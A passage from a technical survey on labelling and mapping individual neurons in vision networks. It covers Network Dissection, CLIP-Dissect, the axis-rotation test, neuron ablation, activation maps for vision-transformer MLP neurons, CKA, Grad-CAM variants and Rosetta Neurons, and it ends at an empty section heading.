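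Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector if its best IoU exceeds 0.04, and label it with the highest-scoring concept. This threshold is low, since an IoU of 0.04 means that less than 8% of the neuron's mask lies on the concept when the two cover equal areas. Bau and colleagues also report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not how networks rank, so the rankings are more reliable than the counts.

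However, a neuron can score low even when every pixel it marks belongs to the concept. If it marks 0.5% of all pixels and the concept covers 10%, its score cannot exceed about 0.05. Broden assigns one of 11 colour names to every pixel, so the average colour covers 9% of pixels, and a neuron that marks 0.5% of pixels, all of that colour, would barely pass.

The threshold also discards 99.5% of a neuron's values, including moderate activations that later layers may use. *Towards a Fuller Understanding of Neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa et al., 2023) addresses this by clustering the neuron's activations into several ranges and searching for a compositional explanation for each range. A compositional explanation replaces the single label with a logical formula, such as "(car OR bus) AND NOT road". The search builds the formula term by term, keeping the candidates with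 the best IoU. A neuron that responds strongly to cars and weakly to any shiny surface can then have a separate description for each response. Longer formulas risk overfitting. Allowing another term can never lower the best available score, because the search can always keep the shorter formula, so some of the improvement may come from chance patterns in the dataset.

### Detectors by layer and by network

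To check the labels, Bau and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, trained here to classify scenes. Raters looked at 15 images with a neuron's most active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. This is easier than predicting where the neuron will be active in a new image. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the extended paper by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), breaks down the results by type of concept. In the table, "interpretable" neurons are those for which raters accepted a description written by a person.

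| Layer | Interpretable neurons | Colour | Texture | Object | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

Colours dominate the first layer and objects dominate the last, which agrees with what Zeiler and Fergus had found by looking at pictures. The automatic labels are reasonably good in conv5 but poor in conv1, because Broden has too few labels for simple patterns.

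Many neurons share a label. In their slides, Zhou and colleagues count 81 object detectors among the 256 conv5 neurons of an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene, but these detect only 40 different objects. Two of the neurons respond to mountains, with IoUs of 0.13 and 0.11. Bau and colleagues therefore compare networks by counting "unique detectors", the distinct concepts that a layer's neurons match.

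By this count, ResNet came first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. The best individual scores differ less consistently between networks. For trains, the highest IoU that Bau and colleagues show is 0.293 in ResNet-152, 0.145 in GoogLeNet and 0.126 in VGG-16, but for dogs all three networks score between 0.20 and 0.22.

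ResNet leads partly because a layer with more neurons has more chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of neurons, VGG came first. They also tripled the width of AlexNet's conv5 to 768 neurons, with slightly altered final layers. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the number of unique detectors rose. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few new concepts.

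Training, as well as architecture, affects which detectors a network develops. AlexNets trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. One trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, as expected, since its input contained no colour. Retraining can also change what a neuron responds to. After Zhou and colleagues retrained a scene network on ImageNet, several of its neurons had become dog detectors.

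The ranking of these networks is now mostly of historical interest, but the progression from colours to objects also appears in a newer ResNet-50. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) groups that network's labelled neurons by category, using a different alignment score. Colours and textures are relatively more common in lower layers, and objects and animals in higher ones. In the last layer, 146 neurons match "dog" and 34 match "insect".

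### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Network Dissection can match neurons only to concepts labelled in its dataset, Broden. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron with a clear meaning scores badly if Broden lacks the concept, so a low score is weak evidence that a neuron is meaningless. The method may also assign the closest available label. For example, it labelled one conv4 neuron in AlexNet "crosswalk" when people had described it as "horizontal lines".

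CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, needs no labelled pixels. According to *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies it to vision transformers, it requires the network, any collection of images and a list of words. CLIP, the paired image and text network, scores how well each word fits each image. The program then records how active each neuron is on the same images and gives the neuron the word whose scores follow its activations most closely. If a neuron's activations for three photographs are 8, 0 and 6, and CLIP associates "dog" with only the first and third, "dog" is a good candidate.

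Users can extend CLIP-Dissect's vocabulary by adding words, whereas extending Broden's would require outlining new regions in images. But CLIP-Dissect loses spatial evidence because it reduces each activation map to one number per image. A neuron that responds to snow and one that responds to skiers could receive the same label if snow and skiers usually appear together. Network Dissection would distinguish the neurons because their maps cover different pixels.

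The labels can also depend on how many images the program uses. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron "python", "sculpture" or "reptiles" as the size of the image set changed. "Python" and "reptiles" are compatible, but "sculpture" fits neither, and someone who ran the method only once would not see that the label changes.

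Other methods generate descriptions instead of choosing from a list. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) describes two of them. MILAN generates a phrase from the images that activate a neuron most, while DnD uses one model to describe those images and a language model to combine the descriptions. Both start from the top-activating images, so they share the bias towards high activations. Researchers can also match neurons in one network with neurons in another, without using words.

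### Rotating the axes

Single neurons may not be the right thing to label. At each grid position, AlexNet's conv5 produces 256 values, which define a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Earlier research had suggested that random directions in such a space were as interpretable as the axes. If so, a neuron's label would be no more significant than the label of an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

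Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the space at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all 256 neurons. Two neurons are enough to illustrate the effect. Suppose $a$ responds only to cars and $b$ only to grass. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

$$a' = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b' = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{2}}$$

On a car, with $a = 4$ and $b = 0$, the new values are 2.8 and −2.8. On grass, with $a = 0$ and $b = 4$, both are 2.8. The map of $a'$ is therefore equally bright on cars and grass, so it matches neither label well. No information is lost, because the old values can be recovered from the two new ones.

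Let $f(x)$ be the full layer's output, $Q$ the rotation and $g$ the rest of the network. If the network undoes the rotation before its next step, it gives the same answers, since $g(Q^T Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$, and its accuracy cannot change. But the rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it by less.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and found a drop in both. They also checked whether a network could learn from rotated values without a built-in correction. Retraining the upper layers of a scene classifier raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% without rotation and to 51.7% with it.

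A network can thus classify equally well with far fewer interpretable axes than training produced. One plausible reason training produced them is that ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives the original axes a role that arbitrary mixtures lack, but the rotation test does not examine the cause. The result gives good reason to draw heatmaps of single neurons rather than of random mixtures. It does not show that every neuron has a meaning, or that each has only one, because it counts concepts across a whole layer.

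Random mixtures are also a weak comparison, because a carefully chosen direction might match a concept better than any neuron does. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision* (2025) learns such directions in ResNet18 and scores them with Network Dissection, using the same cut-off of 0.04. Of the 512 directions, 407 passed, covering 269 concepts that included 165 scenes and 66 objects. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) goes further and treats any single number computed from the input as a unit to try to explain, with the neuron as the simplest case.

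### Removing neurons from a scene classifier

A high IoU shows that a neuron's activity coincides with a concept, but not whether the network uses the neuron. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* by switching off neurons in a VGG-16 trained on 365 types of scene. They also changed the scoring threshold to admit the top 1% of values and replaced the human outlines with the output of a segmentation network, which predicts a label for each pixel. The segmentation network allows 1,825 concepts, but its labels are less reliable than the human outlines, since its mean IoU is only 23.4% for objects.

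The last convolutional layer has 512 neurons, which matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One neuron detects airplanes, although "airplane" was not among the training labels. Its IoU is only 0.09. Bau and colleagues tested the neuron on new data by using its peak activation to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other 998. Balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight, was 85.6%.

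This is impressive for one neuron, but it does not make the neuron a reliable airplane detector. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 images show airplanes and that the error rate is the same for images with and without airplanes. The neuron would pick out about 171 of the airplane images, along with about 14,400 others. "Responds more to airplanes than to other things" is therefore a safer description than "detects airplanes".

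In the removal experiments, Bau and colleagues set a neuron's output to zero at every position without retraining the network. They ranked the neurons by how much removing each one worsened recognition of one scene class in the training images, then measured the effect of removing groups of neurons on held-out images. For "ski resort", the four most important neurons respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. According to Feucht and Bau, removing the snow neuron alone reduces accuracy for that class by 9 to 10%.

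| Neurons removed (of 512) | Ski resort against other scenes (chance: 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern was similar for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

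These results help settle an older dispute. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a finding that removing neurons selective for one class does no more damage to overall accuracy than removing others. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of damage to a single class. Ski resorts are one class in 365, so even complete failure on them would lower overall accuracy by no more than 0.27 points. Removing the 20 neurons lowered it by 0.7 points, so they were also of some use for other scenes.

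Setting neurons to zero can put a network in a state that never occurred in training, which might itself cause some of the damage. This is unlikely to explain most of the ski resort result, since silencing 492 neurons harmed that class far less than silencing 20, as the last row of the table shows. Removing a neuron also cannot confirm its label. The "snow" neuron matters for ski resorts, but it would matter just as much if it responded to any bright, smooth surface.

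The same study shows that a region can be bright even when the object is absent. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort imperceptibly, and the network then classified it as a bedroom. Activity fell in the neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees. It rose in neurons for beds, sofas and heads, at places where the photograph contained none of these.

They also examined a network that generates pictures of churches, where neurons activate before the image exists and can help cause what appears in it. Removing 20 tree neurons cut the area covered by trees by 53.3%. Switching on 20 door neurons at a chosen position often added a door to a building, but almost never to a tree or the sky. Even in this network, the effect of a high value at one position depends on the values around it.

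### Scoring vision transformers

The original Network Dissection software does not accept the features of a vision transformer, so *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations* arranges the token values in the patch grid before scoring. The experiments apply Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect to a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-base and a vision transformer, using the same Broden images and concepts for both methods.

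CLIP-Dissect gave the more varied labels, except on ConvNeXt-base. The paper measures variety by how often the most common label recurs and how many labels are needed to cover 90% of the results. These measures help spot a method that labels everything "sky", but varied labels can still be wrong. The scores come from token embeddings, so they do not directly show how well the much larger set of MLP neurons would match labelled regions.

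The threshold needs particular care in a transformer. With 196 patches per image, the top 0.5% of values averages about one patch per image. If a neuron takes an extreme value at one outlier token in nearly every image, those tokens can make up the entire top 0.5%. The binary masks would then contain the outliers and omit the patches where the neuron responds to image content. Checking how the marked patches are distributed over the dataset before trusting the label would reveal the problem.

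CLIP-Dissect does not use the grid. *From Colors to Classes* uses it to trace the progression from colors to classes through the layers of several vision transformers, and adds a threshold on the similarity scores that leaves poorly matched neurons unlabelled. This is sensible because every neuron would otherwise receive the best-matching word on the list, however poor the match. The labels describe which images activate a neuron, but not which patches.

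## Maps of MLP neurons in vision transformers

Ghiasi and colleagues drew activation maps for transformer neurons, mostly in ViT-B/16, to see which patches activate each neuron. Their figures show three images side by side: one synthesised to excite a neuron, an ImageNet photograph that strongly excites it, and the neuron's activation map for that photograph.

They define the map in general terms. Layer $l$ represents patch $p$ by an array $A_{l,p}$ with $d$ entries. Collecting entry $i$ from all $N$ patches gives

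$$f_{l,i} = \big((A_{l,1})_i,\ (A_{l,2})_i,\ \dots,\ (A_{l,N})_i\big)$$

which has 196 values in ViT-B/16. The definition does not specify which array to use, and every transformer block computes several arrays with one row per patch.

### Why they read the GELU output

Ghiasi and colleagues first synthesised images for single coordinates of the queries, keys and values in the attention step. Each token has a query, a key and a value, each with 768 numbers. The match between one token's query and another's key determines the attention weight, and these weights are used to average the values. The synthesised images were mostly fine, noisy patterns, and those for deep layers looked much like those for early ones. The same procedure gave recognisable textures and objects for the 3,072 numbers at the GELU output. Ghiasi and colleagues judged this by eye from the synthesised images, not from the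 maps.

They suggest crowding as the explanation but have not tested it separately. If a layer has to represent many more features than it has coordinates, each coordinate carries several features at once, while a layer four times as wide can keep them further apart. Consistent with this, their appendix reports that images synthesised for the inputs of attention layers were roughly meaningful in early layers, where they assume there are few features to store, and became harder to read with depth.

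These arrays differ in more than width. GELU acts on each of the 3,072 hidden values separately, whereas no step in standard attention singles out one coordinate of a query or key. Rotating a head's queries and keys together changes every coordinate but none of the attention weights, much as rotating AlexNet's conv5 left that network's predictions unchanged. So there is no strong reason to expect a single query or key coordinate to mean anything, however many coordinates there are. Comparing a narrow layer with GELU to a wide one without it would help separate the effects of width and GELU.

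Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, describe the MLP layer in a way that gives another reason to read the hidden values. Leaving out constants, the layer adds

$$\sum_k h_{p,k}\, v_k$$

to the token of patch $p$, where $h_{p,k}$ is the value of neuron $k$ at that patch and $v_k$ holds the neuron's outgoing weights. The incoming weights determine which pattern the neuron detects, and $v_k$ determines what it writes into the token in response. A bright cell in the map thus has a definite consequence: the neuron adds a large multiple of $v_k$ at that patch.

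To find out what neurons contribute to a layer's output, Vilas and colleagues compared these outgoing weights with the class vectors in the network's final classifier. The closest matches were in deep blocks, and the match peaked higher in MLP layers than in attention layers. In the penultimate MLP layers of most models, the layer's whole output and one of its five most active neurons favoured the same class in 50% to 70% of cases, so single neurons have some influence there. The study left to future work the question of what the incoming weights detect, which is the question a heatmap addresses.

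### Gravel, snow and blacked-out patches

Besides the layer-5 neuron that is active on gravel but not on the lizard, Ghiasi and colleagues show a layer-6 neuron that appears to respond to grass together with snow. In a photograph of a wolf, its map is bright only in the background and dark on every patch that contains part of the animal. Someone who saw only the class label "wolf" and a high peak activation would probably have guessed wrong about what this neuron responds to.

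A neuron like this could help the classifier. When Ghiasi and colleagues masked the labelled object and left only the background, ViT-B/16 had a normalised top-5 accuracy of 31.6%, against 18.7% for ResNet-50. (Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses.) When they masked the background instead, the ViT scored 95.6% against 89.7%, though the masks were rectangular, so some background remained around the object. They didn't remove the grass-and-snow neuron, so the test doesn't show whether that particular neuron contributed to the results.

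These maps are a few selected examples, so they do not establish how many of ViT-B/16's 36,864 MLP neurons are equally clear. The photographs are selected too, because each is among those that activate its neuron most strongly. Ghiasi and colleagues also visualised neurons in 38 models, including DeiT, Swin and several other transformer variants. Readable neurons are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network, but these visualisations still do not show what proportion of neurons are readable.

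Their masking test is better evidence because it does not rely on a few chosen neurons. For each neuron, they took the images that activated it most and called a patch active if its value exceeded 0.5. They replaced all inactive patches with black, then blacked out a growing share of the active ones and measured how much activity remained. If activity at each patch depends mainly on that patch, blacking out 30 of 100 active patches should leave about 70 active. If it depends on the whole image, the decline need not be linear. Every layer except the last showed a roughly linear trend.

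The trend summarises many neurons, so individual neurons may not follow it. Black squares are also unusual input for a network trained on photographs. Even so, the test supports reading maps from the first 11 blocks as local, at least on average.

### The last block

In the final block, where the maps are nearly uniform, a neuron that responds to shopping carts is active even on patches far from the cart. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that this block works like a learned form of average pooling, mixing the tokens until each holds information about the whole image.

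They tested this in two ways. First, they kept the CLS token out of the first 11 blocks, as described earlier, and inserted a fixed value before block 12. They got this value by running the network on the CLS token alone, with no image patches, so it could not contain any information about the photograph. Second, they kept the network intact and applied the classifier trained on the CLS token, without retraining, to a single patch token after the last block.

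| Test on ViT-B/16 | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 84.20% | 97.16% |
| CLS token isolated until the last block | 78.61% | 94.18% |
| Classifier reads one patch, average over patches | 75.75% | 90.99% |
| Classifier reads one patch, best patch | 80.16% | 95.65% |

An average patch covers about 0.5% of the photograph, yet its final token identifies the class three times out of four, so information about the whole image has clearly reached the patches. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that all tokens contain "roughly identical information", but this does not follow, because tokens can differ in ways the classifier ignores. Suppose two patch tokens are (5, 2) and (5, −3), and the classifier uses only the first number. It gives the same answer for both, although their second numbers differ. Top-1 accuracy captures even less of the difference between tokens, since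 it depends only on which class scored highest.

Vilas and colleagues ran a similar test on photographs with outlined objects, which let them compare patches on the object with patches around it. In their ViT-B/16, 67.04% of all final patch tokens gave the correct class the highest score. They made the object comparison in ViT-B/32, whose patches are 32 pixels wide, and the rate was 71.91% for patches on the object and 56.24% for the rest. Both rates are far above chance but they differ clearly, so the last block spreads class information widely but not evenly.

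Vilas and colleagues also found that the patches collect class information from one another. When they switched off attention between different patches, the overall rate in ViT-B/32 fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, but switching off attention between patches and the CLS token did not change it. Some of the information comes from the surroundings alone, since the class could still be identified from 38.68% of the background patches after all object patches were removed from the input.

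Last-block maps also call for caution when the network classifies from the CLS token. Nothing reads the patch tokens after the last attention step, so the bright patches in such a map show MLP activity that cannot affect the predicted class. Training on class labels does not directly shape this activity either. It is computed with weights that training has shaped for the CLS token, which gathers information from the whole image, and this probably explains much of the uniformity.

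### Localisation measured with CKA

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, had come to a different conclusion about the last block. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of neurons by how they group the same images. Let $X$ be a table with one row per image and one column per neuron, and let $Y$ be the same for the other set. The products $K = XX^{T}$ and $L = YY^{T}$ list how similar each pair of images is according to each set. Then

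$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

where HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, centres both tables, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, apart from a constant that cancels. CKA is therefore high when two photographs that look alike to one set of neurons also look alike to the other. The sets can have different sizes, so the method can compare a ViT with a ResNet, or a token with the pixels of a patch.

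Raghu and colleagues compared each token in the final block with the image patches at every position. Tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch, while tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. In the final layers of a ResNet, grid positions matched their own part of the image much less closely. One reason is that ResNets are trained to classify from an average over all positions. A ViT trained with the same averaging instead of a CLS token also lost much of its localisation.

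Much of the "stark contrast" that Ghiasi and colleagues describe between their findings and these comes from a difference in what the tests measure. A token can hold both a trace of its original patch, which CKA detects, and class information, which the classifier detects.

A second experiment by Raghu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the 75.75%. They trained new linear classifiers on single tokens, using ten images per class, and the classifiers for a standard ViT's patch tokens performed poorly even in the highest layers. The discrepancy might arise because they pretrained this ViT on JFT-300M, a much larger dataset than ImageNet, or because they added new classifiers, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues used an ImageNet model with its own classifier. Vilas and colleagues later found that the scores of such added classifiers did not significantly predict which tokens mattered for the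 network's decision, which is a reason to give Raghu and colleagues' experiment less weight.

CKA is also limited as evidence for heatmaps of single neurons, because it stays exactly the same when the axes of a layer are rotated. Random rotation removed most of the concept detectors that Bau and colleagues had counted in AlexNet. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, demonstrate this limitation using small convolutional networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained one group normally and pushed the neurons of another group to specialise in particular digits. CKA with the normal networks was 0.976 for both groups, but a measure of how the neurons were organised was 0.958 for the normal group and 0.502 for the specialised group. High CKA between a token and its patch is therefore evidence about the token as a whole, and any particular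 neuron may behave differently.

Raghu and colleagues' receptive-field measurements are more useful for interpreting maps. Using the derivative that Luo and colleagues had introduced, they found that ViT receptive fields became much more global about halfway through the network but still depended strongly on the central patch. They attribute this dependence to the residual connections. When they measured before the residual addition, MLP outputs still depended strongly on the central patch, but attention outputs depended on it much less. This supports drawing maps from the MLP layer. The measurements are averaged over all channels and 32 images, so here too there may be exceptions.

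The same study used CKA to compare layers across architectures. The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The highest ViT layers resembled no part of the ResNet. Pairing layers by relative depth, such as the middle of one network with the middle of the other, may therefore compare neurons at different stages of processing.

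### Training without labels

The networks in these experiments learned from labelled images. Recent work on self-supervised models, which learn without labels, suggests that the behaviour of late blocks depends a good deal on training. *Spec²R* (Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues, 2026) compared the self-supervised model DINO with DeiT-III, a ViT of the same size trained on labels. It took the three directions along which the final patch tokens vary most and projected the tokens of every block onto them. Each direction gives a grid of values, and a Fourier transform shows how much of the grid consists of smooth regions (low frequencies) and how much of patch-to-patch speckle (high frequencies).

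In DINO, the average frequency fell over the early blocks and did not rise much afterwards, so the grids came to follow the outlines of objects. In DeiT-III, the MLP layers raised it, mainly in blocks 5 to 8, while attention tended to smooth the grid. This complicates drawing maps from the middle blocks of a supervised ViT, where Ghiasi and colleagues found their clearest examples. The two findings are compatible because Wróbel and colleagues measured a few directions in the 768-number tokens, not the hidden MLP neurons.

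Wróbel and colleagues then retrained only the MLP layers and the classifier of DeiT-III, for about 1,300 steps of 64 images each, with a penalty on rising frequencies. After retraining, the best head in the last block placed 85.8% of its attention inside the object's bounding box, up from 66.1%. The figure for DINO is 78.9%. Neither the architecture nor training on labels therefore makes poor localisation unavoidable at the end of a supervised ViT.

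Self-supervision does not guarantee good localisation in the last block either. On another benchmark, which measures the overlap between attention and outlined objects, DINO scored 39.2% in its sixth block and 31.0% in its last. *DINOv3* (2025), which studies a later and much larger model of this family, reports that patch tokens were best for outlining objects when they were least similar to the CLS token. As training continued, the similarity increased and performance on such tasks declined. This fits the idea that patch tokens become less useful for localisation as they take on a summary role. They do not seem to do so by copying the CLS token, at least at the end of the network, since *Growing to See* (2026) reports that patches attend little to it in the final layer of DINOv3-style models.

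None of these studies drew maps of hidden MLP neurons in self-supervised models. Their results make it plausible that late-block maps are more local in DINO than in a supervised ViT, but confirming this would require repeating the masking test on DINO.

### Three meanings of "neuron"

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, treat each of the 768 coordinates of the token itself, rather than each hidden MLP value, as the counterpart of a convolutional channel. These coordinates make up the residual stream, the running total to which each attention and MLP step adds its result. The researchers synthesised images for such coordinates in ViT-B/16 and for channels in three convolutional networks. The ViT images showed dots, lines and stripes in the first two layers and more complex patterns by the fifth.

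This does not necessarily conflict with Ghiasi and colleagues' failures on 768-number arrays, because the ViT images that Zhu and Cangelosi describe for intermediate layers come from layers 1 to 5, and Ghiasi and colleagues also found early layers easier to read. Another drawback of a residual coordinate is that each block adds to the same total, so the coordinate can be active in block 8 only because block 3 activated it, and maps from neighbouring blocks will tend to look alike.

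For some ResNet channels, a residual coordinate is arguably a fairer match than a hidden MLP unit. The output channels of ResNet-50's third stage, like residual coordinates, are sums accumulated over successive blocks, whereas a hidden MLP unit is the output of a single layer. Recording ResNet filters inside a block instead would give a closer match to the hidden units.

A narrower definition counts every combination of token and coordinate as a separate neuron. Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022) use this definition for the residual stream in *Vision Transformer Visualization*, where neuron $(i,j)$ is coordinate $j$ of patch $i$. To picture a neuron before the first block, they multiply the pixels of patch $i$ by the weights of filter $j$. For later blocks, they combine these pictures according to the attention weights. The result shows what attention could have brought to the neuron from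 each part of the image. It is not an activation map, and it largely leaves out the MLP layers.

Nguyen and colleagues also place the pictures for one filter at all patch positions side by side, which brings back the grid and, in effect, the broader meaning of "neuron". One filter emphasised elephants and fish, and another emphasised dogs and cats.

Bertram and colleagues state that a ViT has no canonical neuron axis. They also use token–coordinate pairs, and keep 2,000 of them for analysis. This suits their purpose of comparing how large populations of neurons respond to the same stimuli.

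| What counts as a neuron | Used by | Neurons per block of ViT-B/16 | Values per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden MLP unit | Ghiasi and colleagues | 3,072 | 197 (196 patches and CLS) |
| Residual-stream coordinate | Zhu and Cangelosi | 768 | 197 (196 patches and CLS) |
| Token–coordinate pair | Nguyen and colleagues; Bertram and colleagues | 151,296 | 1 |

Under the last definition, a neuron has a single value per image and so has no activation map. Only the first two definitions can produce heatmaps, and the case for the hidden unit is stronger because GELU gives each unit a separate role and the unit's outgoing weights show how its activity changes the token.

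### The same photograph in more than 100 heatmaps

The consequences of leaving this choice unstated are visible in work on Grad-CAM, a popular method for showing which regions support a predicted class. For a convolutional layer with activation maps $A^k$ of $H$ by $W$ cells, Grad-CAM computes

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

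where $y^c$ is the score of class $c$. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ measures how much the score would rise if neuron $k$ became slightly more active everywhere. The heatmap $L^c$ adds up the maps of all neurons with these weights, so it describes a class and not a neuron. But it needs the same ingredient as a single-neuron map: an array with one grid per channel.

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six tensors in a transformer block that could fill this role: the normalised input to attention, the attention weights, the output of each head, the normalised input to the MLP layer, the MLP layer's output and the residual stream after the block. It computes maps from all six in each of the 12 blocks of a ViT-B/16 for one photograph of a terrier, once with the channels weighted by the gradient at the CLS token and once by the average gradient over patches. With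 the raw attention maps, that makes 156 heatmaps for the same image and class.

Some of the heatmaps concentrate on the dog, while others highlight its surroundings or look almost like a negative of the expected picture. Intermediate blocks often gave more plausible results than the last one, where maps weighted by patch gradients can be nearly blank. The classifier ignores the patch tokens after the last attention step, so their gradients are zero. Such a blank map does not show where the dog is or whether the network found it. One photograph cannot show which array is best, and Wall and colleagues do not claim that it does.

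They also read 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers. Only 26 justified adapting the method to transformers or explicitly relied on earlier work that had done so, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. The sample covers only three publication sources, but it suggests that many papers do not give enough information to reproduce their transformer heatmaps.

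Wall and colleagues' claim that transformers lack the channel-wise activation maps Grad-CAM assumes is too strong for the hidden MLP layer, whose linear step is a 1×1 convolution over the patch grid. Their six candidates do not include that layer, though. The nearest candidate is the MLP layer's output, which is easy to confuse with the hidden layer because both can be called "MLP activations".

Confusing an MLP's hidden neurons with its output coordinates can make two clear neurons look like one polysemantic neuron. Suppose one hidden neuron responds to gravel and another to snow, and both have an outgoing weight of 0.5 to output coordinate 10. If a gravel patch gives the first neuron a value of 4 and a snow patch gives the second a value of 4, each patch adds 2 to that coordinate. Maps of the hidden neurons separate gravel from snow, while a map of coordinate 10 is equally bright on both.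 A caption such as "MLP channel 10, block 6" could refer to either kind of map, and adding "GELU output" or "layer output" would make clear which one is shown.

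## Rosetta Neurons: matching maps between networks

Network Dissection scores a neuron's map against regions that people have labelled. Comparing the map with one from a neuron in another network needs no labels and can show whether different networks develop similar neurons. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) searched networks with different architectures and training for neurons that are active at the same places in the same images. The name refers to the Rosetta Stone, which carries one text in three scripts.

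"Rosetta Neurons: Mining the Common Units in a Model Zoo" compares neurons across eight networks. Five take images as input: three ResNet-50s (trained with class labels, DINO and CLIP) and two ViTs (trained with DINO and MAE). The other three, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image. A GAN's intermediate layers are also spatial grids, so its neurons have activation maps too.

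### From shared images to a correlation

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Draw random latent codes, generate an image from each, and record the maps of all the GAN's neurons.
2. Run the same images through one of the other networks and record its maps after ReLU or GELU.
3. For each pair of neurons, one from each network, enlarge the smaller map to the size of the larger by bilinear interpolation.
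4. Compute the correlation between the two neurons over all positions of all images.
5. Keep the pair only if each neuron is among the other's five best matches.
6. Repeat this with the other networks, and merge the pairs that share a GAN neuron.
7. Group GAN neurons with similar maps into concepts.

The images must come from the GAN because its maps exist only for images it generates. The method therefore cannot match two GANs directly, since it is hard to make both generate the same image. The search compares neurons from all recorded layers, because a concept may appear early in one network and late in another.

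Step 4 uses the Pearson correlation. For neurons $u$ and $v$, with $i$ running over images and $x$ over positions, it is

$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_{i,x}(u_{i,x}-\bar u)(v_{i,x}-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,x}(u_{i,x}-\bar u)^2\ \sum_{i,x}(v_{i,x}-\bar v)^2}}$$

where $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the neurons' means over the whole set of images. The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose there is only one image with four positions, and the maps are (0, 0, 2, 4) and (1, 1, 2, 6). The means are 1.5 and 2.5. Subtracting them leaves (−1.5, −1.5, 0.5, 2.5) and (−1.5, −1.5, −0.5, 3.5). The products of these deviations add up to 13, and their squares add up to 11 and 17, so

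$$r = \frac{13}{\sqrt{11 \cdot 17}} \approx 0.95$$

If the second map is multiplied by ten, the numerator and the denominator both become ten times larger, so $r$ is still 0.95. Adding a constant to a map doesn't change $r$ either, because the mean shifts by the same amount.

Correlation allows neurons to be compared across networks even when their activations are on different scales. An activation of 3 may be extreme for a neuron in a ResNet and ordinary for one in a ViT, so raw values are not directly comparable. Correlation measures each neuron's activations relative to its own mean and spread, calculated over the whole set of images. Unlike a colour scale fitted to each map separately, this keeps a weak response to a photograph weak, so it contributes little to the correlation.

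Two details of the published formulas can mislead someone who implements them. First, Dravid and colleagues call the quantity in step 4 a distance and select neighbours by minimising it, but it is a correlation, so the nearest neighbour is the neuron with the highest value. Minimising it would select the neurons most active where the other neuron is inactive. Second, their formula divides by the two standard deviations but not by the number of positions, so it would give 2.85 instead of 0.95 in the example above. This would be harmless if all pairs had the same number of positions, but the grid size depends on the pair, and pairs compared on large grids would score higher for that reason alone. The omission is probably a notation error, since they say they use Pearson correlation.

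### What the correlation rewards

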